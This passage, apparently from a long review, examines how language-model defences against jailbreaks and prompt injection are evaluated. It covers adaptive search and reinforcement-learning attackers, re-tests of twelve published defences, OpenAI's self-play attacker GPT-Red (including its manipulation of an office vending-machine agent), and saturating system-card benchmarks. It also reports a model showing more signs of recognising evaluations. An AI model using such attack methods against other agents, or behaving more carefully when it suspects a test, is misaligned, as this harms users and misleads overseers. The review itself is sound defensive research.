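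In the same experiments, one attack program did worse than another against GPT-4.1-mini on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. An evaluator who uses single-try results to pick the strongest attack may therefore pick one that is weaker over repeated tries.

Kazdan and colleagues also fit a beta distribution, but they spend more of the budget on the hardest requests, which matter most when k is large. They explain that the common alternative, a straight line through the early results on logarithmic axes, does badly because the points all come from the same tries, so they aren't independent, and because the early part of the curve may not follow the later trend. Some of these lines predicted success rates above 100%. Their own method doesn't cover attackers who use earlier answers to choose the next try, and with 10,000 tries per request the team couldn't check rates below about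 1 in 10,000.

### Forecasting failures that the test never saw

Testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. Microsoft's Phi-4's rate rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

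Some of that rise may be grading error, because the grader can err on any of the 10,000 answers. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would mark 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 answers each, even if no answer was harmful. By the same arithmetic, a grader with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as broken after 10,000 answers each.

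Angell and colleagues also offer a way to measure rare failures with fewer samples. They alter a copy of the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered copy, and correct for the change. If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. It requires the model's weights, so outsiders could use it on GPT-OSS-20B but not on GPT models whose weights OpenAI hasn't released.

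Their estimates varied widely with wording. The team had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without designing the paraphrases as attacks. For one request, Qwen's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst paraphrase. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be far off for another.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) deals with this variation by forecasting the worst query in a large batch. The researchers measure each test query's chance of producing the unwanted output, take the ten queries with the highest chances, and see how quickly the chance rises towards the top of the list. A test of 1,000 queries shows roughly how high the chance is for the worst 1 in 100 and the worst 1 in 1,000. Extending the trend gives an estimate for the worst 1 in 100,000, which a small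 test would probably not include.

The team tested this on Claude models with queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is precise enough to tell a risk of 1 in a million from 1 in 100, but not to rank two similar models. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% underestimated the risk. A simpler statistical method underestimated it 72% of the time. Most of the tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence as a stand-in for useful help, because measuring that takes much less work than sampling and grading whole answers.

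The largest deployments in these experiments were only about 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas popular models handle billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. They acknowledge that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model, which their forecasts don't cover.

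## Re-testing published defences with attackers that adapt

The broadest evidence on how published defences hold up against adaptive attacks comes from Nasr and colleagues, a team with members at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 defences, including the two prompting defences described at the start. They released the results in October 2025, and the paper appeared at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference, in 2026.

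### Twelve defences and their original tests

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, such as the contents of an email, so the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. RPO adds a passage optimised to block jailbreaks.

Three more defences retrain the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which target prompt injection. Another four are filters, separate models that screen text for attacks: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

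The remaining two defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure to repeat the key as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes any of the same actions as in the first run.

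Most of the papers that introduced these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of such defences are usually flawed because they either reuse a fixed collection of old attacks or run a general-purpose attack program with little compute and without adapting it to the defence.

### What the attackers could see

The study tests attackers with the three levels of access described earlier: full access to the model's internals, access to its output probabilities, and access only to its finished answers.

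All the attacks repeat the same cycle of trying an input, observing the result and using it to choose the next input. They came from four sources, which used different feedback:

- The gradient attack used the model's internal calculations, so it needed full access. The team considers such attacks unreliable on language models and ran this one only against RPO.
- The reinforcement-learning attack trained an attacking model on the scores its attempts received. Each session allowed five tries, and the team ran 32 sessions per case. The scores drew on the probability that the target gave to particular outputs, which ChatGPT users can't see.
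- The search attack had a language model propose new inputs after reading the target's earlier responses and a critic model's scores. Against filters, it also saw how confident the filter was. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario.
- Human contestants watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and learned whether each attempt had worked.

### Before and after

The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, compared with 96% for the gradient attack. It succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also got past Data Sentinel every time and switched the model to a different task, which the model did about as accurately as it would have with no defence.

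The MetaSecAlign paper reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Against a Llama model protected by MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with access to MELON's paper and code.

The clearest comparison comes from 80 AgentDojo scenarios in which the team kept the model and defence the same and changed only the attack. The table shows attack success rates for two of the four models. (For Protect AI, the team left out some goals that the filter made impossible by deleting the data the attacker wanted.)

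| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
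| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, so the model would have scored perfectly on a static test with or without a defence. The search attack succeeded against it in about half to four-fifths of scenarios.

The often-quoted contrast between attack success rates of 1% and over 95% for the prompting defences does not hold for every model. The 1% matches Spotlighting's result on the retrained MetaSecAlign model, where the fixed attack succeeded in one of 80 scenarios and search raised the rate to 99%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack already succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting, so the defence looked much weaker there even before search was used.

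PIGuard was the most resistant filter, with a 71% attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences did not make models more robust. That seems too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where the attack success rate was 75% without Spotlighting and 47% with it. The team ran the search only once per scenario and says that results vary a lot between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

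### People against the search program

The team also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text to hide in the data an agent would read. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but they beat every challenge and produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting alone.

Individual attempts often failed, especially against GPT models. Between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, depending on the challenge, whereas the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 43.7% in one case. On one travel task, the rate against GPT-5 rounds to 0.0% with and without a filter, so contestants beat that challenge very rarely, if at all. These rates are only a rough guide to difficulty because they combine submissions from experts, beginners and people who submitted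 the same thing repeatedly.

The contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. The search program succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one contestant succeeded in each. This comparison favours people, since hundreds of them may have tried a scenario that the program attempted once. Only three contestants tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. The contest is therefore good evidence that the program missed attacks a person could find, but weak evidence that a typical person is the better attacker.

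### Separating adaptation from extra tries

Because these tests hold the scenario fixed, harder tasks can't explain the higher success rates. But an adaptive attacker usually gets more tries as well as more feedback, and extra tries raise the success rate even if the attacker learns nothing from them.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured the two effects separately. They built 21 scenarios in which a model has a job, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to customers, and an attacker controls some of the text it reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker kept its memory between rounds, but the defender did not.

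| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising when the contests ended. If only the first round had been scored, all three models would have had nearly perfect and almost identical scores.

Repetition alone could in principle explain this rise. GPT-5.4 had no first-round failures in 315 contests, but its true failure rate in that round could have been almost 1%. At that rate, an attacker making fifteen independent tries would succeed at least once about 13% of the time, more than the 9.5% observed.

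A further experiment makes repetition an unlikely explanation. On three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave two kinds of attacker 15 tries each. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, and those who couldn't won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired. The sample is small, but the gap is too large to be chance.

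GPT-5.4's failure rate also depended on which model attacked it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 15.2% of contests, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 itself each succeeded in 6.7%. An evaluator who used only one of the weaker attackers would have reported less than half the failure rate found with Claude.

GPT-5.4's 9.5% is an average over very uneven results. Two of the 21 scenarios, drafting support replies and reviewing code, account for 20 of its 30 failures, and it had none in 12 others. The figure also depends on what counts as a successful attack. A broader definition raises it to 10.8%, and Jain and colleagues give 11.1% in a conference abstract.

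In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of adaptation differently. They tested eight defences for agents, including detectors, prompt warnings, paraphrasing of outside text and retraining. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defence. The 100 test cases came from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions meant to make an agent do direct harm or steal data.

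One agent used Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The original attacks succeeded against it 56% of the time without a defence and 12% of the time after retraining. The other agent used a small Llama model, and the original attacks succeeded against it only 9% of the time without a defence. The team's adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence on both agents.

On the Llama agent, the adapted attacks did far better than the original ones had done with no defence, so their higher success rates reflect stronger attack text as well as evasion of the defence. Two of the defences allow a fairer comparison, because the team also tested text optimised without regard to the defence. Against a filter that flags unnatural wording, the success rate on Vicuna was 24% for this text and 76% for the adapted text. Against paraphrasing on the Llama agent, the rates were 8% and 54%.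 Both kinds of text were optimised with full access to the model, so the difference comes from taking the defence into account.

A third study, *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026), kept harmful requests fixed and let a program revise the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally come from a developer. GPT-5.1 graded how dangerous each answer was, from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.09 to 0.79 for a small Qwen model and from 0.046 to 0.347 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. An average of 0.347 could mean that a few answers were very dangerous or that many were mildly so, so these scores are not success rates. The attack also requires control of the system prompt, which ordinary chatbot users don't have.

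### The dispute over unlimited attackers

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) argues for assuming a limited budget, because queries cost money and repeated suspicious ones may expose the attacker. A defence that forces an attacker to make thousands of attempts could be useful even if it eventually fails.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, rather than how hard it is to break. Security researchers conventionally assume a well-resourced attacker, so that a defence doesn't pass a test just because the attacker lacked resources. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if that amount is beyond current technology, which a day on a cluster of graphics processors is not.

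The researchers' own query counts weaken the objection further. In scenarios where the search attack succeeded, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The objection is stronger against the reinforcement-learning results, which took at least 160 tries per case and also required training an attacker.

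For prompt injection, feedback may be harder to get than computing power, because someone who plants text in a web page usually can't see how a stranger's agent responds to it. But an attacker could test the text on their own account with the same product. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of inputs against the same model, 67% worked again. Only 12% worked against a different model, so testing helps most when the attacker knows which model the victim uses.

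A defender that remembers earlier attempts is also harder to beat. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, the attacker's success rate was 57.4% when the defender started fresh each time and 31.5% when it kept its memory. Tests that reset the defender are therefore realistic for an attacker who can open new sessions freely, but may overstate the risk from one who can't.

A more recent study, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), limited the attacker's budget and used stronger models. A team of 16 AI agents had at most 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios to make the target model take an action unrelated to the user's request. The target ran without its product's outer defences.

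Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted every attack by three weaker Gemini models over 150 tries. When another copy of Gemini 4 Argon led the attack, it resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries and in 66% after all 320. Under the same attack, the older Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 3% of scenarios after 150 tries and in 1% after 320. The newer model is clearly harder to attack, but its perfect score against weaker attackers overstated its robustness.

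Most of the actions in this test were harmless. The test shows whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, but a model might be more likely to refuse an obviously damaging request. The results therefore don't measure how often attacks would cause serious harm.

A cap on tries doesn't fully describe an attacker's resources either. Kurakin and colleagues gave their attackers a collection of strategies from earlier runs against an older Gemini model, and the cap didn't count those runs. With this collection, a weaker attacker cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance from 91% to 73%. Gemini 4 Argon, as the attacker, gained almost nothing from the collection, but when it could carry successful strategies from one scenario to the next during the test, the target's resistance fell from 35% to 5% under the same cap of 150 tries.

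So near-unlimited computing didn't break most of these defences. The objection is still a good reason not to treat a 95% success rate as a forecast of real attacks, because the rate doesn't account for the attacker's preparation, the chance of detection, or the money or expert time needed.

### Small models and unequal tests

Another complaint is that researchers break defences on small or open models and then generalise to commercial ones. This is a fair criticism of Zhan and colleagues' study, which used only two small models and needed full access to them. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that text from a gradient attack often works on related models but transfers poorly to other families, especially the most advanced models. A successful attack built on Vicuna-7B is therefore weak evidence about whether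 a GPT model is vulnerable.

The same study found that a search attack did significantly better than the gradient attack, even without access to the weights. Nasr and colleagues likewise used search on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, so the objection is much weaker for those results. It still applies to the retraining defences, which outsiders can test only on models whose weights they have.

The results also can't be used to rank the 12 defences, as Nasr and colleagues say. They mostly followed each defence's original test, so the tasks and definitions of success differed, and they chose whichever attack seemed most promising.

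*AutoDojo* (2026) partly solves this problem by giving several adaptive attacks the same number of tries against each defence. Its own attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, 28.0% against PIGuard and 7.7% against a defence called Progent. The best earlier attack succeeded 23.1%, 18.1% and 5.1% of the time in the same three settings. Some defences therefore substantially reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Attacks succeeded against PIGuard 28.0% of the time here but 71% in the earlier study, which shows that the success rate depends on the test as well as the defence.

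Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences they tested, but they left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, so their result doesn't show that every kind of defence fails. They excluded these systems because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They also point out that such systems suit only some tasks and make agents less useful.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. One defence, a check in ordinary program code that inspected each answer before the user saw it, prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence that such a check can protect a known secret, but many harmful answers have no fixed wording for it to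 detect.

### Do broken add-ons matter for a current GPT system?

Most of the 12 defences were academic additions that OpenAI may never have used, so breaking them doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT is vulnerable. The result for GPT-5 Mini with no added defence is more relevant because it tested the model's own training. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 0% for the fixed attack.

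Later GPT models have also failed adaptive tests, though at very different rates. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.4 with its default safety settings on revealed all three planted secrets within ten rounds. In the main set of contests run by Jain and colleagues, it revealed a previous user's secret in only one of 15. Neither result is a general failure rate for GPT-5.4, and neither replaces a test of GPT-6 Astra or of a whole product with its outer safeguards.

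Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, makes the broader complaint that attacks and defences are held to unfair standards. An attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, but a defence has to work across many models and against attackers who adapt, without making the system less useful. The imbalance is real, but much of it comes from what each side claims, because robustness is harder to show than to disprove.

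The inventors' claims matter when interpreting a re-test. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that disagreements about whether a defence works are often disagreements about the threat model. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* describes its re-tests as harder than the original tests and "not a correction of the original papers".

Some researchers now test their own defences against adaptive attackers. *AttriGuard* (2026) proposes a defence for agents and gives its attacker a description of that defence and 200 tries per case. But a weak adaptive attack can still produce a reassuring score. Kurakin and colleagues found that most earlier adaptive attacks can't be rerun on new models, because their creators withheld the code or the attacking model for fear of misuse. The one reproducible open-source attack they found broke only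 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash with its product defences on, while their own attack broke 6 within 25 tries.

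## How OpenAI's tests filled up and were replaced

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety testing, with each major model. The dated cards show when OpenAI could no longer distinguish its models using its own robustness tests, and what it used next. In 2026, GPT-5.5 got a perfect score on a fixed set of prompt injections, but an automated attacker that OpenAI had trained could still break it. The re-tests of published defences show the same pattern.

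### Disallowed content

OpenAI's Standard evaluations check whether a model produces content that the company's policies forbid. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 also reported a newer set, the Production Benchmarks. These resemble difficult conversations from real use, most with several rounds of messages, and OpenAI deliberately made them harder "to provide useful signal". By November 2025, OpenAI described the Standard tests as "relatively saturated" in its GPT-5.1 card.

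OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. This leaves room for later models to improve, but OpenAI warns that the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI has also changed the tests. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) merged the categories for hate and harassment and renamed another. By the GPT-6 Astra card, the main measure covered a model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different cards, so the series is better evidence of when a test became too easy than of how much the models improved over the year.

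A second replacement uses typical conversations instead of hard ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and graded the replies automatically. From the results, OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy, and that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. A test of a few hundred prompts could not detect a change that small. But most users aren't attacking the model, so these rates don't measure what a determined attacker could make it do.

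### Two prompt-injection tests reach the ceiling

The record is most complete for prompt injection. OpenAI's Connectors test hid known attacks in the data a model receives from connected services. A second test, Search and Function-Calling, used much the same format with stronger attacks. The table shows the scores from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, where 1 means the model resisted every attack. The first three rows are for the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

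| Model | Connectors | Search and Function-Calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

Most of the improvement on Connectors came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, when the failure rate fell from 35.1% to 2.9%. From GPT-5.5 on, the test was too easy to distinguish the models, and even Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, nearly matched the best. The harder test still separated them. Terra did better on it than the more expensive Sol, but the difference may be chance, since the card gives no margin of error for these scores.

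In September 2026, OpenAI dropped both tests from the GPT-6 Astra card because recent models had saturated them. The published scores support this for Connectors, but not fully for Search and Function-Calling. The last scores on that test, from eight weeks earlier, imply that between 5% and 10% of the attacks still worked on the GPT-5.6 models. In July, OpenAI had used "saturated" for benchmarks on which a model scored above 97%. Astra may well have passed that mark, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI retired the test without publishing Astra's score.

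### GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play

OpenAI replaced these tests with an attacker model, described in *GPT‑Red* (July 2026). The model works towards a goal, such as getting an agent to leak private data. It sends a prompt, observes how the target responds and tries again.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and defenders learn by competing. For each practice scenario, OpenAI specified what GPT-Red could control, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what would count as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defender fail. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they could not win by ignoring everything they read. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest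 training runs after a model's initial training.

By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. The company had been doing this on a smaller scale for months, using weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.3. Earlier still, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent.

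Three experiments suggest that GPT-Red's skill extends beyond its practice scenarios:

- OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of an earlier prompt-injection contest and compared GPT-Red with human attackers, both against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the people in 13%. OpenAI doesn't say how many tries each side had, which makes the size of the gap hard to interpret.
- On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 did when OpenAI simply told GPT-5.5 to attack, and it used less text to do so. The special training had therefore added something to the attacking ability of an ordinary strong model.
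- GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation in which it could see the agent's actions, then used what it had learned on the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

In the vending-machine test, GPT-Red got most of its feedback from a copy of the agent. This is relevant to the objection that a real attacker rarely sees how a stranger's agent responds.

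GPT-5.6 Sol was much harder for GPT-Red to break, failing on 0.05% of direct injections, in which the attacker is the user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) pointed out that attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. OpenAI added these results to the GPT-5.6 card on August 3, more than three weeks after the model's release.

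GPT-6 Astra followed a month later. The scores given earlier for Astra, 99.99% on direct injections and 99.79% on indirect ones, come from tests with GPT-Red. The direct score was the first OpenAI had published on that test, and OpenAI already called the test saturated. The indirect score rose from 96.23% to near the maximum within weeks.

### What a score against a training opponent can show

OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them. A high score therefore shows that the training worked against GPT-Red, which is an achievement because GPT-Red is a strong attacker. It is weaker evidence that the models can resist attackers that use other methods.

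In the re-tests by Nasr and colleagues, the attackers could adjust to a finished defence. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI finished GPT-Red first and then trained the new model to resist it. GPT-Red could still revise its attacks during a test, but it had not been trained against the finished GPT-5.6. Further training might have raised its success rate, and OpenAI plans to keep training stronger versions of GPT-Red.

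OpenAI calculated GPT-Red's success rates on scenarios it had kept out of training, so a model can't score well just by remembering particular emails or web pages. This shows that the resistance carries over to new settings, though the attacker is still GPT-Red. OpenAI also tested for excessive refusals and found that GPT-5.6's normal abilities were unaffected, so the model is unlikely to have become safe by doing less.

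How OpenAI counts successes affects these scores too. In the contest against human attackers, it measured the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red eventually succeeded. In the system cards, it divides successful attacks by all the queries to the defending model. Suppose GPT-Red sends 200 queries in each of 100 scenarios and succeeds once in 40 of them. The defender has resisted 99.8% of the queries but failed in 40% of the scenarios. OpenAI's figures don't show whether anything like this happened with Astra.

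There is some direct evidence that resistance to GPT-Red only partly carries over to other attacks. On attacks from a contest run by Gray Swan, a security-testing company, Astra's estimated failure rate within 15 tries was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From StrongREJECT to held-out attackers

For jailbreaks, OpenAI has gone further in separating the attackers it tests with from those it trains on. Through the GPT-5 period, its system cards relied on StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark. OpenAI combined harmful requests with known jailbreaks and checked whether the model's answers broke OpenAI's policies. The attacks were fixed, and any developer could study them in advance.

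By July 2026, OpenAI was using simulated attackers that probe the model over a conversation and adapt to its answers, with strategies taken from the company's own red-teaming exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on this jailbreak test as GPT-5.5, even though it had improved a lot against prompt injection. A good score against one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence about the other.

The test measures the worst-case defender success rate, which counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. The rate can only stay level or fall as n grows, so OpenAI plots it as a curve. The attackers adapt within a conversation. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, the attackers also carried lessons from one attempt to the next, but OpenAI doesn't say that the attackers in its test do.

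OpenAI warned that the results vary more at high budgets, where both the model and the grader must get every case right. The company called its July results "directional rather than definitive" and said it was still changing the test.

Chance also affects scores more when each request gets many attempts. If a test has 200 requests and each attack attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the expected score is 99% at n = 1, with a standard error of 0.7 points. At n = 50 it is about 60%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The standard error is about five times larger, but the gap between models can grow more than that. A model with half the failure rate per attempt would score 99.5% at n = 1 and about 78% at n = 50, so its lead would grow from half a point to 17 points. Most of this benefit comes from running 50 times as many conversations. Scoring each conversation separately would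 distinguish the two models about equally well, but both scores would be close to perfect.

Astra did better than earlier models on the multi-turn test. OpenAI regards this as promising evidence that its training generalises, because it held the test's attackers out of training and they were "quite different" from the ones it trained on. The result is better evidence than a score against GPT-Red, since Astra had no chance to learn these attackers' patterns. It is still limited evidence, because OpenAI designed both groups of attackers and has not said in detail how they differ.

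In Astra's card, OpenAI also brought back a static jailbreak test, with new prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Only half the prompts came from a held-out attacker, so comparing the two halves is more useful than combining their scores, which can hide a difference. For example, a model that refused every attack from a familiar source and 90% of those from an unfamiliar one would score 95% overall.

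At least one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests is still far enough from its ceiling to measure further improvement. On a set of requests about cyberattacks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5%, a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%.

It is hard to keep an attacker held out from model development. OpenAI reproduces the jailbreaks that testers report, fixes them and tests again. It also checks that each new model resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. This makes the product safer, but the attacker becomes a less independent test of the next model.

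The search for new jailbreaks has become very large. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, about 80 years' work for a single chip, to look for universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is one reusable input that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The hours of computing don't measure how many such jailbreaks remained.

### The models of October and November 2026

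On October 7, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Sol, the model for paying ChatGPT users, and GPT-6 Luna, the one for free users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a section on multi-turn jailbreaks but no separate section on the static test that Astra's card had introduced a month earlier. Both models beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the multi-turn test at every attacker budget, according to the scores in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a report by 鲍 (Bao) on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The next table compares their prompt-injection results with the earlier ones.

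| Model | Direct injections resisted | Indirect injections resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.95% | 96.23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.99% | 99.79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.99% | 97.13% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.79% | 95.80% |

The direct test no longer separates Astra from GPT-6 Sol. On the indirect test, GPT-6 Sol still failed about 14 times as often as Astra, and Luna 20 times as often. A test can therefore be nearly useless for measuring progress in the strongest model and still show that a cheaper one, which may have far more users, is easier to attack. Luna scored slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI's warning about comparing cards applies to a difference that small.

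In July, OpenAI wrote that each successive GPT release was more robust than the last. But its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, reported that jailbreak resistance had worsened in both models and that OpenAI had responded by changing which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits the company with reporting them plainly but says the change only partly made up for the loss.

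Changing what a model refuses is different from making it harder to manipulate. A model that refuses a wider range of requests gives attackers fewer openings and will probably score higher on a jailbreak test, but it may also turn away more people with legitimate questions.

The November card also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its scores will overstate how carefully it behaves in use. Mowshowitz expects safety tests to become more misleading over time, so he interprets an unchanged score on the alignment tests as a sign that alignment has worsened.

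### A record kept by the developer

OpenAI chooses these tests, runs them, decides when to retire them and reports the results. Readers can't see which tests it ran but didn't report. They also can't repeat the GPT-Red tests, because OpenAI keeps the attacker inside the company to prevent misuse. That is a good reason, but it means readers have to trust OpenAI for the 99.79% figure.

Some changes that improve the tests also make scores harder to compare over time. For example, before using its direct-injection scenarios with GPT-Red, OpenAI revised the grading to remove ambiguity and make the grader harder to trick. Scores from before and after the revision don't measure quite the same thing.

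The cards do include results that are unfavorable to OpenAI. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was no better than GPT-5.5 against multi-turn jailbreaks and that GPT-6.2 was worse than its predecessor. It also declared its own tests saturated when it could have kept reporting perfect scores. These admissions make the cards a more credible history of the tests, but they can't show what the tests missed.

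Outside testers can sometimes fill that gap. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and described the work in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One early version had OpenAI's system-level biology filters turned off, so only the model's own training could stop harmful requests. On a benchmark of requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, this version rarely refused, unlike earlier models tested in the same way, including GPT-6 Astra. The versions with full production safeguards refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed the problem.

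SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions of the model on November 6. With the filters still off, the updated model refused every request on the same benchmark. OpenAI may already have known about the weakness from its own tests, but the second result is still weaker evidence than the first, because by then OpenAI knew what SecureBio's test had found.

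## What human attackers find after the automated tests are passed

SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 with a fixed benchmark. Other outside groups have people attack the models, either in open contests with prizes or in small expert teams. These attackers still find ways past GPT models that score almost perfectly on OpenAI's automated tests, although the best-defended models now take more work to break.

### How an arena collects attacks

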